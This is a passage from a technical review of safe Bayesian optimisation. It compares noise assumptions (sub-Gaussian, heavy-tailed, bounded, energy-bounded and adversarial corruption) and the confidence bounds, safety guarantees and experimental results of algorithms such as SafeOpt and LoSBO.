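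The second repair is to divide the total failure probability among the steps, as Teutsch and colleagues do, and set p to each step's share. For a run of 200 steps with a total of 0.1, each step gets p = 0.0005. The first step then needs about 14,800 draws and the last about 36,000, which still takes little computation for a standard distribution. The larger bounds raise the first multiplier in the running example from 6.9 to about 37. If the noise were normal with standard deviation 0.1, the multiplier would rise only from 3.6 to 5.1.

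If the noise has the same distribution at every setting, the experimenter can instead simulate whole runs of 200 errors each. The largest norm among 66 such runs bounds the norm of the real errors with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001. This bound also holds at every earlier step, because adding errors can't reduce the norm. For Student's t noise with 10 degrees of freedom and scale 1, it is about 18 at every step. The norm of the step-by-step bounds grows from about 3 to about 55, so simulating whole runs requires more caution early on and less later.

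A limit on the sum of squared errors also allows a sharper interval. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, start from such a limit, G², and make no assumption about the distribution or independence of the errors. One of their bounds has the multiplier

√( B² + G²/λ − yᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹y ).

After one reading of 0.2 in the running example, with G = 0.59, this is 6.0 instead of 6.9. Their theorem requires every measured setting to be different, so it does not directly cover an algorithm that measures the same setting more than once.

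A reading can also show that a sampled bound may have failed. If |f| is at most 1 and the noise bound E_1 = 0.59 holds, no reading can exceed 1.59. The reading of 2.36 in the earlier example would therefore show that at least one of these assumptions had failed, and the experimenter could stop before trying a new setting.

### What the experiments tested

Tokmak and colleagues ran two synthetic tests and one robot simulation, all with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001. In the first test, the noise was uniform between −0.001 and 0.001, and the safety threshold excluded the lowest 40% of the function's values. The new algorithm found the maximum safely and performed about as well as the standard method with R = 0.001. With λ = 0.01, however, the noise adds at most 0.1 to the new multiplier after 100 measurements, while B contributes 1. Both methods therefore used almost the same intervals, so the test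 is of little use for judging how much the sampled bounds reduce exploration.

The second test used heavy-tailed noise that depended on the setting a. Each error was |a|/5 times a Student's t variable with 10 degrees of freedom. The standard method tried an unsafe setting, while the new algorithm explored more cautiously and stayed safe.

Tokmak and colleagues gave the standard method R = 0.00001 in this test. At a = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22, more than 20,000 times R. With λ = 0.001, the standard multiplier after one reading is about 1.001, so the method treated its readings as practically exact. Normal noise of the same size could have caused the violation just as easily. The violation shows that a badly wrong noise scale is dangerous, but the test cannot separate this effect from that of heavy tails.

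A fairer comparison would set R to the actual standard deviation. After one reading at a = 1, the standard multiplier would then be about 25, slightly larger than the new algorithm's typical value of 21. After 100 readings at a = 1, the standard multiplier would be about 29 and the new algorithm's about 240. The sub-Gaussian guarantee would still not cover Student's t noise, but a method with the correct scale might well have stayed safe in this test, and it would have explored much faster.

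In the third experiment, the algorithm tuned the controller of a simulated Franka Emika robot arm that had to reach a target position. The two tuned parameters set the weights from which a standard design method computes the controller's gains. The reward favoured reaching the target quickly with small inputs, and the safety function required the distance to the target to shrink sufficiently. The task was difficult because the safety function was low in the region with the best rewards. Over 200 iterations, the algorithm improved the reward without any unsafe trials. The assumed noise was normal, with a variance of 0.0001 at every setting, so the run shows that the method can tune a controller under noise that SafeOpt's usual assumption already covers.

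### Sampling the function as well as the noise

The January 2026 talk repeats the whole-run theorem with p still undivided. A follow-up paper, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), makes a weaker claim for a different algorithm. Its theorem, labelled "Per-iteration safety", guarantees the safety of each trial separately.

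Their method removes the need for B by treating f as random too. It draws a function from a chosen model and draws an error for each reading. It then subtracts the errors from the readings and adjusts the function as little as possible so that it passes through the corrected readings. After many repetitions, the highest and lowest sampled values at each setting form the interval. In an example with 1,000 settings, the general scenario theorem required 21,338 functions. Counting how many functions gave the highest or lowest value at some setting reduced this to 674.

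The probability in this guarantee is an average over possible functions as well as over noise, so it does not bound the risk for one particular f. The guarantee also depends on the sampled functions having the same distribution as f given the readings. The paper treats this as a modelling assumption because its sampling rule generally differs from exact Bayesian updating. The difference matters for outliers. Exact updating would allow for the possibility that an extreme reading contains an extreme error, but this rule draws the errors as if the reading were ordinary. For example, if the reading at x is 2.36 and the true value is 0.2, the envelope at x contains the truth only if at least one simulated error is 2.16 or more. The chance of this is about 7% with the Student's t noise of the running example and 674 functions.

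Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on a real Furuta pendulum, which balances a rod on the end of a rotating arm. They tuned two controller gains under limits on both angles and assumed uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05. The controller improved over 20 iterations without a safety violation. With p = 0.1, the per-step guarantee would have allowed two unsafe trials on average.

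## Bounded noise: guarantees that hold with certainty

Every guarantee so far has had a failure probability. If an experimenter knows that no measurement error exceeds E in absolute value, a guarantee can hold with certainty, but it must then hold even when errors do not cancel.

The term "bounded noise" covers two assumptions. In the original SafeOpt proof, and in the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds above, the errors stay between −E and E and have mean zero, so they average out. Control engineers often assume only the bound. The errors may then all be positive, they may depend on one another, or somebody may choose them to mislead the algorithm. Averaging does not remove a constant bias, such as that of the sensor described earlier that always reads 0.05 too high.

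If a sensor has a constant bias of 0.05, an algorithm that assumes zero-mean noise would learn f + 0.05 and could certify settings where f is 0.05 below the threshold. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, call the zero-mean assumption harmless because any constant bias can become part of f. That is right for their application, where f describes how a system moves from one state to the next and a steady push is part of the motion.

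### Certifying a setting from one reading

Fiedler and colleagues built LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, on the weaker assumption. After a reading y at a setting x, the algorithm adds x′ to the safe set if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings and L limits the slope of f. This is SafeOpt's drop rule with y − E in place of the model's lower bound. The error in y is at most E, so f(x) ≥ y − E, and hence f(x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. The same argument applies at every step, starting from the initial safe set, so the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting. No part of the proof involves chance. It holds for runs of any length and for any way of choosing the next setting.

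Fiedler and colleagues point out that the bound may differ for positive and negative errors, change over time and depend on the setting. The safety proof uses only the limit on positive errors, so a reading that is far too low slows the search but cannot make it accept an unsafe setting. This helps with the skewed controller scores described earlier, where a bad starting position can lower a score a lot. For safety, E only has to cover how far a lucky start can raise the score above its average. Any known limit on how far f can fall over a given distance can also replace the slope limit.

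Control engineers call this reasoning set membership. They consider every function that obeys the slope limit and agrees with all readings to within E, and take the lowest value any of them has at x′. That value is the largest of y_i − E − L·d(x_i, x′) over all readings, so no rule can guarantee more than LoSBO's from the same two assumptions. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, trace the idea to work on system identification by Milanese and Novara in 2004.

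LoSBO still fits a Gaussian process, but uses it only to choose which certified setting to measure next. The kernel, the norm bound B and the confidence multiplier therefore affect speed but not safety. In one test, Fiedler and colleagues gave the model a length scale four times too large, which amounts to assuming that f varies much more gently than it does. They report that SafeOpt then tried unsafe settings in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since the average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above the 1% that SafeOpt was supposed to guarantee.

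Under this rule, each reading certifies a ball of radius (y − E − h)/L around its setting, and the safe set is the union of these balls and the initial set. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball with an ordinary continuous optimiser, so it doesn't need a grid of candidate settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the rule to several safety functions, each with its own slope limit.

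### LoSBO against SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 100 random functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 measurements per run. The noise was uniform between −0.01 and 0.01. They measured performance as how far the function's value at the algorithm's final choice exceeded h, divided by how far the function's true maximum exceeded h.

| | SafeOpt, correct norm bound (10) | SafeOpt, norm bound 20 | LoSBO |
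|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe trial | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs unable to start exploring | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Final performance | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

The noise explains very little of this difference. With the experiment's regularisation of λ = 0.01, SafeOpt's interval after one reading extends about 1.03 to each side of its estimate, and about 1.00 of that comes from the norm bound. LoSBO subtracts only 0.02. A smaller λ would have suited such accurate readings better. With λ = 0.0001, the interval would extend only 0.14 to each side, so SafeOpt would probably have started much more often.

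LoSBO was also given unusually good information about f. Its slope limit L was the steepest slope of the true function on a fine grid, plus 10%. Doubling L halves the radius of every ball. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest taking L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave the practitioner to judge whether the value is credible. Estimating L from trials on the real system does not solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe.

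The 0.02 that LoSBO subtracts is twice the true noise bound. Subtracting 0.01 would also be safe, but a setting with f just above h could then return a reading below h, which may lead an operator to trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. With twice the bound, f at any newly admitted setting is at least h + 0.01, so no reading there can fall below h.

LoSBO has no proof that it eventually explores everything it safely could. SafeOpt's proof does not carry over, because it requires the same model to pick settings and certify them. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the algorithm can fail to explore in some cases, though they saw none in their experiments. The doubled margin makes such a case easy to build. Suppose that for every step from a setting x in the current safe set to a setting x′ outside it, f(x) − L·d(x, x′) lies between h and h + 0.01. The Gaussian process may correctly mark x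 as worth measuring for expansion. But a reading at x is at most f(x) + 0.01, so once the algorithm subtracts 0.02, the result is always too low to admit x′. The algorithm may keep measuring x forever. Fiedler and colleagues say users can tune the confidence multiplier if performance disappoints, but that would not help here, because the multiplier plays no part in admitting settings.

### The best of several readings

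If the algorithm measures one setting n times, each reading minus E is a valid lower bound on f, so the largest reading minus E is too. This bound still holds if the experimenter repeats disappointing trials and keeps only the best result, although this selection would invalidate a guarantee based on averages.

This bound is closer to f when the noise gets near +E more often. The table gives how far the bound falls below f on average.

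| Errors | 1 reading | 9 readings | 99 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −E and E | E | 0.2E | 0.02E |
| Normal with standard deviation E/5, cut off at ±E | E | 0.70E | 0.50E |
| Always −E | 2E | 2E | 2E |

For uniform noise the shortfall is 2E/(n+1), which shrinks faster than the error of an average, which falls as 1/√n. Normal errors rarely come near the limit, so the bound tightens slowly. In the last row every reading is f − E, so the bound stays at f − 2E however many readings are taken.

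No method can improve the bound in that last case from these readings alone. If every reading at x equals y, the true value may be y + E with every error equal to −E, or y − E with every error equal to +E. Both produce the same data, so a lower bound that holds with certainty cannot lie above y − E. By contrast, Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that one reading at x with error +E and one with error −E determine f(x) exactly, because only their midpoint lies within E of both. This works only if E is tight. If the stated E is 0.1 larger than any error that occurs, the lower bound always stays at least 0.1 below f.

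In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) study vehicles that learn their own dynamics while driving or flying. They assume that the disturbances are both sub-Gaussian, so the model improves with data, and bounded, so each plan can allow for the worst disturbance. Their guarantee holds with high probability, but they cannot explore to a tolerance below a limit proportional to the noise bound. The disturbance moves the vehicle, so a plan must leave room for it even when the model is perfect.

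### Combining readings through a kernel

LoSBO's rule certifies x′ from whichever single reading gives the best bound. If the user knows a norm bound B, several readings together can say more about f than any one of them. Scharnhorst and colleagues derive the tightest interval that B and E allow. The lower bound at x is the smallest possible value c_0 in the following problem, where c_1, …, c_t are candidate values of f at the measured settings:

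minimise c_0 subject to |c_i − y_i| ≤ E for every reading, and cᵀK⁻¹c ≤ B².

The vector c contains all the candidate values, including c_0, and K is the kernel matrix of x and the measured settings. cᵀK⁻¹c is the squared norm of the least complex function that takes these values, so the second condition rules out functions that are too complex. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it reliably. Repeated readings at a setting add conditions on the same c_i. A new reading can only remove candidate functions, so the interval never widens.

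Solving such a problem for every candidate setting takes time, and several groups have derived formulas instead. The deterministic bound of Reed and colleagues is

|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ σ_t(x)·√(B² − q) + E·Σ|w_i|,

where the w_i are the regression weights and q is the smallest value of (y − v)ᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹(y − v) over all error vectors v whose entries stay within E. It works for any λ above zero. The error splits into the same two parts as before, but the second term now assumes that every error pushes the estimate in the worst direction.

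Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, had earlier derived a similar formula based on the function that passes exactly through the readings. Their formula requires distinct measured settings and an invertible kernel matrix. An older formula by Hashimoto and colleagues sets λ = E² and uses the multiplier √(B² + t − yᵀ(K_t + E²I)⁻¹y), which can grow like √t.

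A small example shows how much these choices matter. Three settings lie on a line, with similarity 0.9 between neighbours under a squared exponential kernel. The first two each return a reading of 0.6. Let E = 0.1, B = 1 and h = 0. The third setting is certified if its lower bound is at least zero. LoSBO's rule here uses 0.447, the largest drop that the kernel allows between neighbours, in place of L times the distance, so that every row is based on the same information about f.

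| Method | Lower bound at the third setting |
|---|---|
| Optimal bound of Scharnhorst and colleagues | 0.082 |
| LoSBO's rule, subtracting E | 0.053 |
| Formula of Maddalena and colleagues, no smoothing | 0.028 |
| Formula of Reed and colleagues, λ = 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Hashimoto's formula | −0.012 |
| SafeOpt's drop rule, sub-Gaussian with R = 0.1, 99% confidence | −0.35 |

In the worst case that determines the optimal bound, f falls from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.082, so the first reading is too low and the second too high. The formulas give lower values because they assume two incompatible sets of errors at once, one that makes f look as simple as possible and another that shifts the estimate as far as possible. Extrapolation makes the effect on the lower bound large. In the formula without smoothing, the weights for the third setting are −0.81 and 1.63, so noise lowers the bound by 2.4E, compared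 with E under LoSBO's rule.

The sub-Gaussian interval in the last row is wider despite its weaker guarantee, because it has to allow for rare large errors that bounded noise excludes, and smoothing widens it further. At a single setting, it needs 27 readings to extend less than 0.1 to each side, while the rule "reading plus or minus E" needs one. With more readings than that, the sub-Gaussian interval becomes narrower if the errors have mean zero. Teutsch and colleagues are right that deterministic bounds are overly conservative for large data sets of independent readings, but 30 flights of a quadrotor don't provide that kind of data.

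In the experiments, the width of the intervals depended strongly on where the measurements were placed. Scharnhorst and colleagues took 100 readings of a two-dimensional function with E = 1. Along one line through the domain, the optimal interval was on average 8.9 wide with readings on a regular grid and 19.0 wide with readings at random places. The formula gave widths of 21.1 and 34.6. In a one-dimensional test by Maddalena and colleagues, going from 20 to 100 readings reduced the average width from 1.20 to 0.73 for one bound and from 1.35 to 0.74 for the other, but the intervals grew at the edges of the domain. In two dimensions, 44 extra readings along the boundary reduced the average error bound from 3.60 to 2.66. Safe exploration cannot freely add such readings, because it is not yet allowed to measure at the boundary of the known region.

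Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, explain how these results fit together. They give each reading its own regularisation λ_i, collected in a diagonal matrix Λ, and prove that the usual Gaussian process interval is valid with the multiplier

β = √( B² + Σ E²/λ_i − yᵀ(K_t + Λ)⁻¹y )

for every choice of positive λ_i. The best choice at each x gives the optimal bound of Scharnhorst and colleagues. Hashimoto's formula is the special case in which every λ_i equals E², which explains why it is loose. With one reading at x itself, letting λ_1 shrink to zero gives the interval y ± E, and letting it grow without limit gives the range that holds before any data. An optimiser that stops early still returns a valid interval. Solving the original minimisation directly lacks this safeguard, because an unfinished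 search for the lowest value of f stops too high.

They tested the methods by estimating the sideways and vertical acceleration of a simulated quadrotor in wind up to eight times stronger horizontally than vertically. The new method could account for this difference, while the older ones had to assume the strongest wind in every direction. They measured how far each method's bound exceeded the optimal one, as a fraction of the bound that holds before any data. With 100 readings, the average excess was 0.22 for the method of Scharnhorst and colleagues and 0.70 for the formula of Reed and colleagues. The new method, limited to 100 optimisation steps, came within rounding error of the optimum. With 1,000 readings, the same number of steps left an average excess of 0.15.

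### Limited total energy

The limit on the sum of squared errors, G², from the previous section is a weaker assumption than a bound on each error. If each of 100 errors is at most 0.1 in size, their squares sum to at most 1, so G = 1 is valid. But G = 1 also allows one error of 1 alongside 99 perfect readings. Lahr and colleagues derive the optimal interval for this assumption by choosing λ separately at each x in the multiplier given earlier. With one reading, this interval equals the one for E = G. With more readings of bounded noise, it is wider than the interval of Scharnhorst and colleagues, but computing it requires a search over only one number.

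They compared the energy bound with the sub-Gaussian interval on simulated zero-mean noise bounded by 0.01, setting G² to 0.0001 times the number of readings. The energy bound gave much smaller intervals when data were scarce. Beyond a certain number of readings it hardly improved, because G² grew with every reading, while the sub-Gaussian interval kept shrinking. If G stayed fixed, repeated readings at one setting would determine f there, because the average of n readings could be wrong by at most G/√n, even if every error had the same sign. The 2026 theorem allows such repeats, unlike the 2025 one. A fixed G suits a disturbance that happens once, such as a single gust, and resembles the budgets that limit an adversary's total corruption.

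### Getting below the noise level

When they again assume that the noise has zero mean, Reed and colleagues replace E·Σ|w_i| with E‖w‖√(2 ln(2/δ)), the Hoeffding-type term from the bounds fitted to each noise class. After 100 readings at one setting, this term is about 0.27E for a failure probability of 5%, while the deterministic term is still about E.

They tested both bounds on a simulated linear system with two outputs and noise of up to 0.1 in each. Summed over the outputs, the deterministic bound averaged 0.84 and the probabilistic one 0.50 with a squared exponential kernel. With a kernel built from a neural network, the averages fell to 0.33 and 0.12, the second of which is below the maximum summed noise of 0.2. But they trained the network on 1,000 sample points, which an experimenter with only a few safe settings would not have. Their argument that the old norm bound remains valid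 for the new kernel is also only informal. The probabilistic bound applies to one setting at a time and to data collected beforehand, so it does not by itself make SafeOpt safe.

Their control example illustrates how much weaker a safety guarantee can be when the error bound must hold with certainty. They computed a lower limit on the probability that a simulated pendulum stays in a safe region for one time step. The limit was 99.9% with the probabilistic error bound (which itself held with 95% confidence), 92.3% with their deterministic bound and 49.9% with Hashimoto's. It falls by the same amount with each further step, so after ten steps the deterministic bound guarantees only about 23%.

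### Where E comes from, and one reading outside it

A deterministic guarantee is only as certain as the noise bound E, which sometimes comes from physics. Reed and colleagues argue that real systems cannot move infinitely far in one time step and that engineers usually filter out extreme measurements. The physical argument gives a bound, though often a loose one. A filter gives one only if it limits the error itself, and discarding implausible readings does not ensure that the rest are within E of the truth.

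If E is estimated from past errors, the guarantee holds only with some probability. Suppose an experimenter has recorded n errors against a reference instrument and takes the largest as E. If later errors are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the chance that at least one of the next 30 exceeds E is 30/(n + 30). Reducing this chance to 1% takes 2,970 calibration readings. With heavy tails, a bound that almost never fails may also be too large to use. In the running example with Student's t noise, E = 0.5 is five times the scale of the noise, yet about one in five runs of 30 readings contains a positive error above it. Reducing that share to 1% would require an E of about 1.5, while f itself never exceeds 1.

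If one error is E + a, LoSBO may admit settings where f is up to a below the threshold. Earlier accurate readings do not prevent this, because LoSBO acts on the most favourable reading, and a reading with a large positive error is likely to be the most favourable. SafeOpt's model averages a bad reading with the good ones.

If two readings at the same setting differ by more than 2E, they cannot both be within E of f, so at least one violates the noise bound. In the optimisation problem of Scharnhorst and colleagues, such a contradiction leaves no function that satisfies all the conditions, and they advise increasing E until one exists. The increased E may still be too small to guarantee safety. If one error is 1.2 and another is 0, the readings become consistent once E reaches 0.6, half the real error. A contradiction may also come from a wrong B, and the data do not show which assumption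 failed. An experimenter who encounters a contradiction should stop expanding the safe set and find the cause. If occasional violations are unavoidable, a known limit on their number is enough to restore certainty. If at most m readings at a setting have errors above E, the (m+1)-th largest reading minus E is still a valid lower bound.

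## Adversarially corrupted measurements

An adversary who can falsify measurements can introduce errors at the settings where they do the most harm. The same analysis covers unintended faults, such as a contaminated sample or a sensor that fails for a few trials. If every measurement could be wrong by any amount, the measurements would carry no information, so each model of corruption limits what the adversary can change. It also specifies what the adversary knows when making the change.

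Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, add a corruption c_t to each noisy reading:

y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t + c_t(x_t).

Their adversary knows f, all earlier settings and readings, and the probabilities with which the algorithm will pick its next setting. Before the pick, the adversary fixes a corruption for every possible setting. The largest absolute corruption in each round counts toward a total that may not exceed C. In *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022), the adversary sees the chosen setting before deciding the corruption. The literature calls the first adversary weak and the second strong. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) shows that the achievable regret differs between the two in linear problems. They are equivalent for SafeOpt,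 because it picks settings by a deterministic rule that the adversary can also compute.

A single extreme reading can exceed any budget on corruption size. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) therefore limits the number of corrupted readings to T_c and allows each corruption to be any size, even infinite.

Kirschner and Krause studied a milder model, in which the corruption cannot depend on the chosen setting. According to Bogunovic and colleagues, an optimiser in this model can achieve roughly the usual regret by comparing settings in pairs, even if the adversary corrupts every reading. This doesn't help with safety, because a disturbance that raises all readings equally preserves the ranking of the settings but can lift an unsafe setting's reading above the threshold h.

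Corrupting the setting is a separate problem from corrupting the reading. Cai and Scarlett (2021), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, treat both. When they study corrupted settings, the adversary leaves the readings alone but moves the final choice by up to a fixed distance, so the best choice is on a broad peak. If an adversary could also move settings during safe exploration, wider error intervals would not be enough, because every setting within that distance of a chosen one would have to be safe.

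### How far a budget can move the estimate

The model's mean is a weighted sum of the readings, so corruption shifts it by Σ w_i c_i. The most damaging choice is to spend the whole budget on the reading with the largest weight. Hence

|Σ w_i c_i| ≤ C · max|w_i| ≤ C · √(Σ w_i²) ≤ C · σ_t(x)/√λ.

The last step uses λ Σ w_i² ≤ σ_t²(x), which follows from the earlier bound on the noise-free error. Bogunovic and colleagues prove the same final bound with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Adding C/√λ to the confidence multiplier β_t therefore keeps the interval valid. The bound on the shift holds with certainty, however the algorithm chose its settings, so SafeOpt can use this multiplier and keep its original guarantee, provided C is correct.

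In the running example, λ = 0.01, so a budget of C = 1 adds 10 to the multiplier, which is then 14.7 instead of 4.7 after one reading. Without the extra term, an adversary could get the unsafe neighbour certified by raising the first reading by 0.73. The extra term increases the required corruption to 1.73, which exceeds the budget.

Reducing the half-width at one setting to 0.2 now takes 58 readings, compared with seven without corruption. Most of the extra readings are needed because the formula is loose. After n readings at one setting, each weight is about 1/n, so corruption within the budget can move the estimate by only about C/n, but the formula allows for C/√n. The algorithm can compute the weights, so it can instead add C · max|w_i| to each side of the ordinary interval, which reduces the number of readings needed to 15. With either method, the corruption part of the interval shrinks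 towards zero, unlike the interval for noise that is bounded at each step but otherwise arbitrary.

### Regret with a known budget

The 2020 algorithm for a known C is GP-UCB with the wider multiplier. Corruption adds a term of order C√(γ_T T) to its regret, so C multiplies a quantity that grows at least as fast as √T.

The 2022 algorithm avoids this by repeating measurements. It works in epochs of increasing length:

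1. It plans the epoch by repeatedly choosing the setting with the largest σ. It recomputes σ only after det(I + K/λ) has grown by a constant factor, so the plan contains few distinct settings.
2. It measures each planned setting many times, giving each at least a share of order 1/γ_T of the epoch.
3. It fits the regression to this epoch's readings alone and drops every candidate whose upper bound is below the best lower bound.

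An adversary needs n times as much budget to shift the average of n readings as to shift one reading by the same amount. The regret is of order √(Tγ_T) + C·γ_T^(3/2) on a finite set of settings, and C no longer multiplies √T. Ordinary regression already gives equal weights to readings at identical settings, so it returns the same estimate as the averaging that Bogunovic and colleagues present as a new robust estimator. The improvement comes from repeating readings at the same setting and from a sharper error bound.

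Cai and Scarlett show how much regret is unavoidable. They consider functions that are nearly flat except for a bump in one of M places. The adversary pushes every reading to zero, which uses little of its budget C unless the algorithm measures near the bump. An algorithm that sees only zeros cannot tell where the bump is. They choose the bump's height so that the budget lasts the whole run for at least half of the places, which gives a regret of order C·M. The result holds even when there is no noise and C is known, but only for deterministic algorithms.

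| Regret due to corruption | Squared exponential kernel, d dimensions | Matérn kernel, ν = 5/2, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB with wider multiplier (2020) | C·√(T(ln T)^d) | C·T^0.64 |
| Phased elimination (2022) | C·(ln T)^(3d/2) | C·T^0.43 |
| Lower limit | C·(ln T)^(d/2) | C^0.56·T^0.44 |

The table leaves out constants and minor logarithms. In the Matérn column, the regret due to noise adds at least T^0.64 to both upper bounds, so they are consistent with the lower bound even when C is small.

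Bogunovic and colleagues compared the algorithms on a synthetic function and a simulated robot that pushes an object to a target. Each problem had 100 settings, and each run had 50,000 measurements with a corruption budget of 50 or 100. Ordinary GP-UCB failed under four of the five attacks on the synthetic function and under two on the robot task. Both robust algorithms withstood all five attacks, and the simpler one from 2020 generally had lower regret.

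These experiments are weak evidence for safety. Both robust algorithms used only a tenth of the corruption allowance that the theory requires, or a simplified version of it. Four of the attacks only lowered readings, to make good settings look bad, whereas an attack on safety would raise readings near the boundary of the safe set.

### Rare corruptions of any size

Ezzerg and colleagues keep Gaussian process regression but give each reading its own noise variance. They compare the reading with a reference value g(x). If the two differ by at most L, the reading counts in full. If the difference exceeds L by an amount u, the regression uses the noise variance

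λ · (1 + u²/c²),

where c is a chosen scale, and slightly adjusts the reading. An extreme reading then has almost no influence. With λ = 0.01, g = 0, L = 1.4 and c = 0.1, a single reading of 2.36 produces an estimate of about 1.2 at that setting, while a reading of 23.6 produces an estimate of about 0.05.

For uncorrupted readings to keep their full weight when g = 0, the limit L must cover the largest possible |f| plus the noise. A limit that large can also give full weight to a dangerous corruption. In the running example, a reading of 0.93 is enough for SafeOpt's drop rule to admit the unsafe neighbour, and it counts in full because it is well below the limit of 1.4. A second version of the algorithm uses an earlier robust fit as the reference, but its theorem requires L to cover that fit's error bound.

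Protection against such moderate corruptions has to come from a wider interval. The multiplier gains a term proportional to √T_c. The whole interval is then multiplied by

Ψ = √( 1 + a(1 + a) ), with a = T_c/λ when k(x,x) ≤ 1,

because the regression cannot tell which readings are honest and may understate the remaining uncertainty. With λ = 0.01, allowing for a single corrupted reading makes Ψ about 100. The first multiplier is then at least 470, so the interval cannot certify anything in the running example.

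Ezzerg and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than T with up to about T^(1/4) corrupted readings for the fixed reference and T^(1/7) for the adaptive one. For T = 10,000, these powers are 10 and 3.7. Without corruption, the regret bound is the same as for GP-UCB.

In the experiments, the number of corrupted readings grew as T^(1/3), faster than the theorems allow. On a one-dimensional test function, the adversary returned low values near the optimum and high values far from it. GP-UCB had the highest regret, and the adaptive version did well. On a 36-parameter lunar-lander task, no method converged within 300 trials, but both versions beat GP-UCB. The results don't test the intervals from the theorems, because the algorithms estimated T_c by counting readings outside the limit L and used a fixed guess for the size of f.

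In another experiment, the algorithms tuned an image classifier while an adversary simulated crashes, each recorded as a score of −2. The robust methods had lower regret because they ignored the crashes. The task had no safety limit, although the paper describes this robustness as a capability for "safe optimisation". In safe exploration, ignoring a crash would discard a warning, as truncation can.

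If the number of corrupted readings, T_c, is known, taking a median of means over repeated readings at a certified setting is a defence that needs fewer measurements, because the corrupted readings can spoil at most T_c groups. Allowing for five corrupted readings raises the number of groups needed for a one-in-a-million failure probability from 111 to 148.

### When the budget is unknown

Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett also give algorithms for cases where the corruption budget is uncertain. When the budget is known to be either zero or C, the algorithm runs two copies of the optimiser. Each trial goes to the slow copy with probability 1/C and otherwise to the fast copy. The adversary must fix the corruption before the draw, so the expected corruption that reaches the slow copy is at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total corruption reaching it is at most 3 + B_0 ln(1/δ), where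 B_0 limits each single corruption, and the slow copy's confidence intervals only have to allow for this amount. The fast copy uses ordinary intervals but avoids settings that the slow copy has ruled out. If the fast copy's upper bound is below the slow copy's lower bound anywhere, corruption must have occurred, and the algorithm switches to the method for known C.

If C is completely unknown, the algorithm runs about log₂ T copies, and copy ℓ receives each trial with probability 2^(−ℓ). The intervals are reliable in every copy for which 2^ℓ is at least C, and the less robust copies also avoid any settings that these copies rule out. The regret is at most about C times the usual bound, up to logarithmic factors.

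In optimisation, a copy with invalid intervals only adds regret, but in safe exploration it could certify an unsafe setting. To be safe for every C up to T, the algorithm could let only the most robust copy certify new settings. In a run of 10,000 trials this is copy 14, which receives each trial with probability 1/16,384, so it will more likely than not receive no readings. Relying on a less robust copy means assuming a limit on C.

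Algorithms for other function classes also allow errors during learning. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) starts with a high guess for the corruption budget C and lowers it each epoch. Once the guess falls below the true budget, the adversary may be able to make the algorithm eliminate the best option. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, weight each reading by the model's confidence at the chosen option, and their algorithm's regret is close to the best possible whether or not C is known. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) handles an unknown C for functions with a limited slope, though a gap remains between its upper and lower regret bounds.

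Comparing two situations shows that a hard safety limit rules out any such solution. Suppose the starting safe set contains only x, and the algorithm must decide whether to try its neighbour x′. As before, the kernel similarity is 0.9, B = 1 and h = 0.

| | f(x) | f(x′) | Corruption | Average reading at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 0.6 | 0.5 | None | 0.6 |
| Corrupted readings | 0.4 | −0.03 | +0.2 on every reading | 0.6 |

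Both functions satisfy the norm bound, with norms of about 0.61 and 0.98. Until the algorithm tries x′, its readings have the same distribution in both situations, so it is equally likely to try x′ within n trials. When the readings are corrupted, x′ is unsafe, and the corruption over n trials totals only 0.2n. If the guarantee must hold for every finite C, it must cover this adversary for every n. The probability of ever trying x′ can therefore be at most δ, even when no readings are corrupted and x′ is safe.

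The same argument applies to any setting that the norm bound and the starting information do not already certify. An algorithm for unknown C therefore cannot both guarantee safety and reliably expand the safe set. Randomising its choices does not help, because the adversary adds the same amount whichever trial comes next. A sensor that always reads 0.2 too high has the same effect as an intelligent adversary. The impossibility also holds when T_c is unknown.

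If the algorithm knows that the adversary's budget is C = 1, it can rule out this attack after six readings, because raising all six by 0.2 would exceed the budget. It must still consider other attacks and the random noise. A few readings from a trusted second instrument could also help rule out the attack by revealing the difference between 0.4 and 0.6.

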